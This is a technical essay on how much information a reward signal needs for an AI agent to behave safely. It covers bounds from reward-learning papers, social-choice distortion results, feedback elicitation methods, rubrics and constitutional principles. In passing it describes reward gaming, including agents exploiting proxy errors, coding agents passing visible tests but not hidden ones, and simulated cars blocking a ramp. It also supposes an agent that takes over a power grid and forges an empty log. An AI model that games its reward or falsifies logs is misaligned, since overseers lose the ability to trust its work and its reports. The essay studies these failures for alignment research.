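Attainability matters far more than how rare safe outcomes are. If attainability is one in a million, a designer who relied only on yes-or-no comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. That number is large but plausible, since Wang and colleagues trained on 15 million pairs. At one in a billion, the designer would need at least 2.3 billion. Nobody has measured attainability for a real agent, so we don't know which row describes one.

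For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is misleading because the formula measures the bits needed to find a safe outcome, not the bits needed to write one down. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, finding one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its description is. Finding one would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

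Most of this information is needed because the reward is fixed in advance. A designer who already knew which of the million groups was attainable would need 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Comparisons of an agent's actual behavior provide some of this knowledge, which is one reason *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) recommends learning preferences while the agent acts. Developers often collect comparisons on the current model's outputs, so the claim that the results cover any objective from modern industrial pipelines seems too broad.

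A proxy that meets the minimum can still be unsafe. Van Roy describes an agent that can reach a large prize only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step, and each attempt begins with a wait of about 100 steps. Pursuing the prize repeatedly earns roughly 1 per step. If the proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent will stay there forever and earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible.

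Comparisons can easily cause this mistake, because people prefer clips in which the agent is getting closer to its goal. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on comparisons in the game Montezuma's Revenge, it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top. Such a proxy may contain a lot of information about the true reward, but it still fails because of one error in the wrong place.

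### When one judgment covers many outcomes

The theorem applies to a chatbot that receives one of a million equally likely prompts and can write any answer. An outcome is a prompt and an answer, and its attainability is one in a million because the model doesn't choose the prompt. If one answer in a hundred is acceptable, a safe objective again needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 bits per prompt. Reward models don't need separate information for every prompt because they generalize, but the theorem rules out generalization by assuming independent rewards.

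Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are divided into known classes. Rewards are independent across classes but identical within a class, so one judgment covers a whole class. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the attainability of the most attainable class, meaning the agent's best chance of ending up in that class.

They argue that this hardly helps. Similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so in the extreme case either every outcome in a class is attainable or none is. A class is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the minimum doesn't change.

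But this result depends on that assumption. If each outcome is instead attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others, a class of a thousand outcomes has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an attainable one. This reduces the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. With a million outcomes in the class, the chance rises to 63%, and the minimum falls to under 4 bits.

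The independent version often seems more accurate when an outcome records a whole future. An agent can't choose the exact log file a power grid will produce next year, because the file depends on the weather and on the second each customer turns on a heater. These details make any particular file nearly unattainable, but they don't affect how good the outcome is. If we group all the files from a well-run year into one class, a competent agent might reach that class quite reliably.

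A single class like this is enough to make the minimum tiny. In the grid example, doing nothing preserves the contemporary value. If the outcome shows whether the agent acted, and all futures in which it didn't are about equally good, the designer could reward only inaction. That agent would be safe by the paper's definition, though useless. The minimum stays large only if futures in the class differ enough in value. For instance, an agent might be able to take over the grid and forge an empty log, so futures with an empty log would no longer all be about equally good.

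A small minimum doesn't show that specification is easy either. Suppose the agent can always cause a blackout. This outcome has an attainability of 1, so the formula gives a minimum of only 2.3 bits, but a reliable way to cause a blackout doesn't help a designer find safe outcomes. The designer may still need the whole contingency plan, even though the theorem doesn't prove it.

The amount of information a designer must convey therefore depends mainly on how many independent facts determine what people want. If the true reward depended on only ten known features, like the judge's utility in the earlier counting example, a few hundred bits could be enough for any number of outcomes. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) also ties the requirement to the complexity of values. It models human judgment and its expression as a channel with limited capacity and derives lower and upper bounds on the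 error from that capacity. It leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work.

### What happens as the agent gains abilities

Under the formula, the minimum information a safe objective needs falls or stays the same as an agent gains policies. This is because attainability depends on the best available policy, so an additional policy can raise it but never lower it. In the simple case, if an agent could attain every outcome, the objective would need only 2.3 bits, because the designer could name one good outcome and wouldn't need any alternatives.

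Adding outcomes doesn't reverse this by itself, because the formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and adding to a list can't lower its maximum. That maximum falls only if the old outcomes become harder to bring about. This could happen when an agent moves from fixing one bug to running a system for a year, because each old result then splits into many possible continuations. If an outcome with an attainability of 0.1 splits into a thousand equally likely continuations that the agent can't control, each has an attainability of 0.0001. If every outcome splits this way and the continuations have independent rewards, the minimum rises a thousandfold. If the continuations of each outcome are equally good, the second version of the theorem puts them back into one class and the increase disappears.

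The baselines can also change. Under the theorem's assumptions, the primordial value is the average true reward of an outcome, so new policies don't affect it. It falls if the newly possible outcomes are mostly worse than the old ones. Lowering b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the information needed per group from 2.3 to 5.6 bits. Better policies may also raise the contemporary value, which lets the designer demand more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the information needed from 2.3 to 5.5 bits. Both effects are small compared with that of attainability.

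In this model, the agent becomes dangerous by learning what its actions lead to and then optimizing fully, not by having a longer list of actions. With the same policies but no knowledge of their effects, the agent could do no better than the contemporary value, but it also couldn't steer toward extreme outcomes. The theorem supports the worry about growing capability when capability means better knowledge, stronger optimization, or tasks whose consequences vary more in ways people care about.

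### Whether knowledge from pretraining counts

Mutual information includes everything the proxy reflects about the true reward, whether it came from comparisons or elsewhere. A reward model starts as a language model trained on trillions of words, many of them about what people want. If pretraining supplies some of the required bits, comparisons need to supply only the rest. The figure of 2.3 million comparisons therefore applies to a reward model that starts with no information about the true reward.

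Pretraining doesn't remove the need for this information, but bits from existing text cost much less than bits from paid labelers. In the best case, the model already represents the designer's values along with many others, and comparisons only have to indicate which set to use, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million possibilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a separate result that shows how valuable shared starting beliefs can be. In this framework, N people and AI systems exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives approximately agree. In the worst case, this takes on the order of M · N² · log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the permitted disagreement. For one class of protocols, in which the participants first establish common starting beliefs and each bit has a limited effect, the requirement is of order

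M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε))

where D is now the number of possible states of the world and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the term that contains D is 100,000, while demanding agreement to within 1% adds only about 7. If the starting beliefs already match, ν is zero and the number of states drops out. Pretraining on human text probably brings a model's beliefs closer to people's, which would reduce this term. But agreeing on an estimate is a different task from choosing a safe policy, so the numbers don't carry over to the theorem of Marklund and colleagues.

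What a model learns in pretraining can also be wrong. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It scored every word fragment in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in this way before any preference training.

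They then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely remove it, and even then a similar gap remained between these models and ones based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another developer's reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve features of the original language model.

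Two reward models that learn from the same data and still disagree can't both be right about the designer's preferences. The comparisons in these experiments weren't chosen to settle this difference, so targeted ones might settle it much faster. But a developer has to know about a bias to target it, and single-word answers test only a small part of what a model absorbed. Pretraining can supply many of the bits a safe objective needs, along with errors that comparisons may never correct.

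### A little information and a little optimization

An agent whose proxy contains too few bits can still be useful if it doesn't optimize fully, a result called Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and moves toward higher proxy reward under a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount gives an average true reward above the contemporary value when optimized at a suitable strength. The only condition is that the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

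Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. A hint about which is better that is right 55% of the time contains only 0.007 bits, and following it raises the average value from 0.50 to 0.51.

The general proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. Shrinking η can make the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. When optimization begins, the average true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so its helpful and harmful effects cancel at this stage, and a small enough first step always raises the average true reward.

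An agent that fully optimizes a proxy with little information can do worse than one following an uninformed policy worth 0.5. In the simple case with an attainability of one in a million, a proxy with a thousand bits allows an average true reward of at most 0.014, barely above the 0.01 from an unrelated reward. A million bits allow at most 0.28.

Goldilocks' law has the same shape as the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but it establishes only what can exist, without giving the size of the improvement or how strongly to optimize before stopping. Its proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the true reward. A reward model that consistently overrates flattery makes a different kind of error, and if the most flattering starting policies are also the worst, even the first optimization step can lower the true reward.

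Skalse and colleagues draw a similar recommendation from their theorem on hackable proxies: restricting the available policies, controlling the optimization, or finding an approach that doesn't optimize a reward. Limiting the policies or the optimization also gives up some of what a more capable agent could have achieved. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a model that developers stop training early and then freeze will still act after release as if it were maximizing a reward.

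## What richer or more frequent feedback recovers

A developer can collect better information instead of limiting how strongly a capable model optimizes. In theory, a few well-chosen questions recover a surprising amount of information, though most are harder to answer than "which is better?"

### Adding a few numbers to a ranking

Suppose each person ranks m options and then answers a few questions of the form "how much is this option worth to you?" In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) call these value queries and study how few are enough. Their simplest rule asks each person only about their favorite option and picks the option with the largest total of reported values. That option has at least 1/m of the sum of all reported values, and no option can be worth more in total than that sum, so the distortion is at most m. Without the question,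 a deterministic rule has distortion of order m², even when everyone's utilities add up to the same total, an assumption the one-question rule doesn't need.

A second method reduces the loss to a constant. With 1,000 options, the developer asks how much a person's favorite is worth to them, then finds the lowest-ranked option worth at least half as much. The developer repeats the search for a quarter, an eighth, and so on down to 1/1,024, which makes ten cut-offs. Each takes about ten questions to find, because every answer halves the stretch of the ranking where the cut-off can lie. After about 100 questions, the developer knows the person's utility for each option to within a factor of 2, except for options worth less than 1/1,024 of the favorite.

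The developer then rounds utilities down, counts the tiny ones as zero, and picks the option with the highest total. Rounding removes at most half of the best option's welfare. The utilities counted as zero add up to at most 1/1,024 of the total value of everyone's favorites, and the winner has at least 1/1,000 of that total. The best option is therefore at most about three times as good as the winner. With m options, the method needs on the order of log² m questions per person. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that any deterministic rule needs at least on the order of log m questions per person to keep the loss within a constant factor.

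In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah determine the best possible distortion when each person answers a small fixed number of questions. With m options and λ questions per person, it is of order m^(1/λ). For 1,000 options, that is about 1,000 with one question, 32 with two and 10 with three, ignoring constant factors. Their two-question method first asks about favorites, as above. It then chooses a committee of √m options such that, for any option outside the committee, the people who prefer that option to every committee member account for at most c/√m of the total value reported so far, where c is a constant. The second question asks each person how much they value their favorite committee member.

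Let o be the best option. The people who prefer o to the whole committee contribute at most c/√m of the total value of favorites to o's welfare, so their contribution is at most c√m times the winner's welfare. Everyone else values o no more than their favorite committee member, so they contribute at most √m times the winner's welfare. The loss is then at most (1 + c)√m. The theorem that guarantees such a committee has a c of about 32, so for 1,000 options the bound is about 1,040, slightly worse than the bound for one question. The second question improves the guarantee only for longer lists, unless good committees are easier to find in practice than in the worst case.

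One question can be enough to keep average distortion low when utilities are drawn independently from a common distribution. Caragiannis and Fehrs give a randomized one-question rule whose average distortion grows only with the logarithms of m and σ²/μ², where μ is the mean utility and σ² is the variance. Rare, very large utilities therefore raise distortion much less than they would under a rule that uses only rankings.

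All of this assumes each person's ranking is known, and ranking 1,000 options takes more than 8,500 comparisons per person. The numbers people give must also be on a common scale, since someone who doubles every value doubles their influence. The guarantees of Amanatidis and colleagues still hold, with worse constants, if each answer is within a constant factor of the truth. They also show that when everyone's utilities have the same total, a developer can replace the value queries with about as many yes-or-no questions like "is A at least three times as good as B?", which people may find easier.

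Larger errors need a different approach. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) treats reported values as predictions that may be wrong, and analyzes how well a rule can perform when they are accurate while still limiting the loss when they aren't. Such errors are a realistic concern, since labelers who stated their willingness to pay agreed on only about two thirds of shared examples. Value queries narrow the identification gap, but noisy answers leave a separate sampling gap.

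### Marking strong preferences

Labelers often rate how strong their preferences are, but developers have commonly discarded these ratings. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah estimate how much such information is worth. In their model, people rank the options and mark any place in the ranking where utility drops sharply, say by at least half. A vegetarian choosing between four restaurants might mark the drop between the two with good vegetarian dishes and the two without.

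Suppose there are 1,000 options and about 32 equal groups of people, each with a different favorite. One group marks a sharp drop at every step, so its favorite must be worth at least half of each member's total utility. The other groups make no marks. A rule that ignores the marks can't distinguish this group from the others, and in the worst case it loses a factor of about 16. A rule that uses the marks can choose this group's favorite and lose at most a factor of 4. Ignoring the marks therefore makes the worst-case loss at least 4 times as large in this example, and that ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the number of options.

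The example depends on people volunteering useful marks. Requiring everyone to mark every sharp drop does not guarantee a better result for randomized rules, because the worst-case loss is still of order √m, whatever size of drop the developer asks about. A person who makes no marks may value all 1,000 options equally, at 0.001 each, but they would submit the same unmarked list if their utility fell by slightly less than half at every step, making their favorite worth about 0.5. For deterministic rules, Kahng and colleagues leave open whether compulsory marks could help. Their lower bound on the worst-case loss at the most favorable setting is of order m^(5/4), or about 5,600 for 1,000 options, compared with a million for rankings alone.

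Marks take little effort to collect, particularly for developers who already collect strength ratings. They narrow the identification gap where preferences change sharply, as they might between a safe answer and a dangerous one, but they miss large differences that build up gradually.

### Choosing a better question

Asking for a ranking and adding to it may be the wrong place to start. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, let the designer choose the question as well as the rule for combining the answers. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, then found how many bits each person has to supply, up to logarithmic factors. Everyone answers the same question. If the designer fixes it in advance, a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per person. If the designer draws it at random, about m/d³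 bits are enough. For 1,000 options, this gives:

| Distortion d | Fixed question (m/d) | Random question (m/d³) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 bits | 125 bits |
| 5 | 200 bits | 8 bits |
| 10 | 100 bits | 1 bit |

A full ranking contains about 8,500 bits and can still lose a factor of order √m. Many of those bits record the order of options that nobody would choose. A better fixed question asks people to name their top few options and give a rough value for each.

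The figures in the table leave out logarithmic factors, which matter a lot at this size. Naming one option out of 1,000 takes 10 bits. With only 10 bits, the best fixed question asks for a favorite, and the loss is of order m², or a million, whereas the formula m/d gives 100. The table is best read as a guide to how the requirement grows. A model with ten times as many options needs about ten times as many bits per person for the same guarantee.

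That growth disappears if the developer can ask different people different questions. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The developer shows each person one option and a random number between 0 and 1, and asks whether the option is worth more than that number. Someone who values the option at 0.3 will say yes 30% of the time, so the share of people who say yes estimates the option's average utility. Amanatidis and colleagues describe earlier work with random thresholds in which distortion approaches 1 as the number of people grows.

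Each answer in this scheme is a single bit, like a comparison, and it conveys cardinal information because the threshold is random. The chance of a yes follows a straight line, so the answers give correct averages. Random errors have a similar effect in the Bradley–Terry model, but the chance of a yes there follows a logistic curve, which understates large differences.

Random thresholds require people to judge whether an answer is worth more than, say, 0.37 on a shared scale, and Anshelevich and colleagues point out that people may not know their own utilities at all. The number of people needed also grows with the number of options, m. About 100 judgments per option give a standard error of at most 0.05, so 1,000 unrelated options require about 100,000 judgments. Random thresholds can close the identification gap in principle, but the sampling gap still grows with m unless a reward model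 generalizes from one option to another.

### Letting questions depend on earlier answers

When utilities behave like distances, full rankings keep the loss, called distortion, to a factor of 3 for any number of options, but full rankings are hard to collect. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) shows that if everyone answers the same question with b bits in a single round, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1, where m is the number of options.

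Several rounds can do much better. In *Tree Plurality Veto*, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026) first ask everyone for their favorite, group people by their answers, and arrange the groups as the leaves of a tree. Where branches meet, the people on those branches rank only the winners from below, and Plurality Veto picks one to move up. Each level adds at most 2 to the distortion, so the distortion after r rounds is at most 2r − 1.

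The table shows this calculation for 1,000 options, each of which is at least one person's favorite. The last column shows Kempe's bound for a single round with the same number of bits.

| Rounds | Options ranked at a time | Bits per person | Distortion at most | One round with the same bits: at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,530 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 245 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 75 | 7 | 25 |
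| 11 | 2 | 20 | 21 | 99 |

With four rounds, each person supplies less than 1% of the information in a full ranking, and the guarantee is only a little more than twice as bad. Collecting the feedback takes longer, because each round has to wait for the previous one and the same people have to come back.

Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, study a setting closer to RLHF, in which each person answers only t comparisons. With m options, any deterministic method then has a worst-case distortion of at least m/t − 1. With 1,000 options and ten comparisons per person, each person sees at most 20 options, so some option is judged by at most 2% of people. The comparisons don't show whether everyone else loves or hates that option, and distortion can reach 99. With 10,000 options and still ten comparisons per person, it can reach 999. More options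 therefore increase the worst-case distortion even under the distance assumption, which would cap it at 3 if people ranked everything.

How close a developer can get to that lower bound depends on how the developer picks the comparisons. For 1,000 options and ten comparisons per person, the orders of growth, without constants or logarithms, are:

| What a person's questions can depend on | Growth | Size |
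|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all questions fixed in advance | m²/t | 100,000 |
| That person's own earlier answers | m²/t² | 10,000 |
| Other people's earlier answers | m/t | 100 |

Most of the improvement comes from using other people's earlier answers, which doesn't require anyone to return for a second session. The method drops options that lost in earlier people's comparisons and asks later people about the remaining ones.

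Developers who compare successive versions of a model could also reduce distortion by running a knockout tournament. If each new version faces only the current winner, 999 majority contests between 1,000 versions can produce a distortion of almost 2,000. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos show in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* that a knockout tournament with the same number of contests has a distortion of order log m, where m is the number of versions. For 1,000 versions, that is about 10 before constants. The developer has to keep the old versions available for the tournament.

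These lower bounds apply to deterministic methods. Kempe notes that picking a random person and using their favorite has an expected distortion below 3, and this method needs only one person's answer. But that person would still need 999 comparisons to find their favorite among 1,000 options, and few developers would want to base a model's behavior on one labeler's taste.

### Comparing what the model does now

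Collecting new comparisons during training also lets later questions depend on earlier answers, because training on one batch changes the model that produces the responses compared in the next.

Fresh comparisons clearly help with a behavior that becomes common. Suppose a behavior appears in one in 10,000 of the old model's answers and one in ten of the new model's. The 60,000 answers in 30,000 old comparisons include about six examples. If those examples are about as good as the answers they are compared with, the standard error of the behavior's scaled utility is about 0.8, which is too large for the estimate to be much use. The same number of comparisons between the new model's answers includes about 6,000 examples and reduces the standard error to 0.03. Even 3,000 fresh comparisons would reduce it to 0.08, so a developer can get most of the benefit from a batch a tenth of the size.

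Fresh comparisons are also good for catching the mistakes that matter most. A flaw that appears in one answer in a thousand will rarely turn up in a random sample from the old model. If the reward model overrates the flaw, training makes it common, and labelers comparing current outputs will see it repeatedly. Theory also supports this, since RLHF's worst-case loss is smallest when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

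The experimental support is more modest. In the 2025 experiment with Llama 3, drawing both answers from the current model, instead of one from the current model and one from the initial model, raised the final win rate by less than two percentage points. More rounds might have widened the difference. Both versions used some outputs from the current model, so the experiment probably understates the disadvantage of a fully fixed dataset. A reward model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show how human labelers would cope with answers that become more alike and more sophisticated every round.

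Refreshing the comparisons narrows the sampling gap for the outputs that matter and the optimization gap that opens when training exploits errors in the reward model. It doesn't narrow the identification gap, because Ana and Ben would also rank a new set of contract summaries identically. Labeling has to keep pace with training because each batch of labels loses value as the model changes. AI judges are faster, but the model also learns their mistakes.

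### When judges can't assess the new behavior

Fresh comparisons help only if the judge can tell which answer is better. Suppose one answer is sound and the other reads more smoothly but has a hidden flaw. A judge who misses the flaw picks the flawed answer 55% of the time, and a judge who finds it always picks the sound one.

| How often judges find the flaw | How often the flawed answer wins |
|---|---|
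| 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 1% | 54% |

Once judges find the flaw less than about 9% of the time, the majority prefers the wrong answer. Collecting more comparisons then makes the reward model more confident in the mistake. Refreshing the data could make things worse, because each round of training favors answers whose flaws judges missed, so the remaining flaws will tend to be the hardest to find.

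In this example, a developer would do better to spend money on improving each judgment than on collecting more of them. Giving judges more time, letting them run the code or look up the sources, or having another model point out possible errors might raise detection from 5% to 20%. That would reverse the majority, which no number of quick comparisons could do. However, a developer may not know the detection rate, because measuring it requires answers with known flaws. Planting errors in otherwise good answers gives an estimate, but a model's own errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

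This kind of error doesn't clearly belong to any of the three gaps. Like the identification gap, it remains however much data is collected, but a perfect judge wouldn't make it. For very capable models, it may be a bigger problem than any of the three, because all the methods above assume that people's answers reflect what they would want if they understood the options.

### Tests, rubrics and principles

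An automatic test also returns one bit, pass or fail, but it compares an answer with a fixed standard. It can fail every answer in a batch, whereas a comparison between two wrong answers still has a winner. Pass rates are also cardinal. If passing is all that matters, a policy that passes 60% of the time is better than one that passes 40% by a known amount, and the developer can average the results over prompts. Tests cost almost nothing to run on the model's latest outputs, so they can narrow both the identification and sampling gaps.

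Rewards of this kind are already standard in post-training alongside comparisons, but someone has to write the tests, and many qualities have no good test. The optimization gap also remains, since coding agents that pass nearly all the visible tests do worse on hidden ones. A test also can't determine how much a correct but rude answer should lose to a polite one with a small mistake. Developers who combine test results with reward model scores have to decide for themselves how to weigh correctness against politeness.

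A rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, can specify exchange rates directly. Ana's rubric for contract summaries might give zero points to any summary that omits the penalty clause, 0.9 to any that includes it, and another 0.1 if a summary that includes it is also well written. Ben's rubric would be the same except that completeness earns 0.2 and good writing 0.8. These rubrics reproduce both people's utilities exactly, including the relative weight of completeness and good writing, the one fact that no comparison of single summaries could reveal.

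Without the rule about the missing clause, Ben's rubric would only add 0.2 for completeness and 0.8 for style. The well-written summary without the penalty clause would then score 0.8 and the complete but clumsy one 0.2, which reverses his preference. Comparisons would expose this mistake immediately, so they are a useful check on a rubric even though they couldn't have supplied its weights.

Rubrics become less reliable as a model gains abilities, because they neither reward nor penalize new behaviors that their criteria don't cover. If such a behavior helps satisfy a listed criterion, training may encourage it regardless of its other effects, as when simulated cars blocked a highway ramp to raise the average speed. Rubrics therefore narrow the identification gap for the features their writers thought of, but can widen the optimization gap. They also require expert time for each kind of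 task and depend on a judge, often another model, to assess accurately whether an answer meets each criterion.

In constitutional AI, a few pages of written principles can influence millions of a model's judgments, including judgments about behavior that no person has compared. This works best if pretraining has already taught the model most of what the principles refer to. Using principles saves a lot of labeling, but the developer has to rely on the model's interpretation wherever the principles are vague or conflict.

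Explaining the reasons for good behavior may help a model apply it more widely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. After a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior fell almost to zero in a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also reduced misbehavior, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

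The last result suggests that relying on more examples of the same kind is risky, and that reasons and principles can carry information those examples don't. Principles could in theory narrow the identification and sampling gaps for behaviors that nobody has compared. To find out whether they do so for a particular new ability, a developer has to check the model's actual behavior, with judges who understand it.
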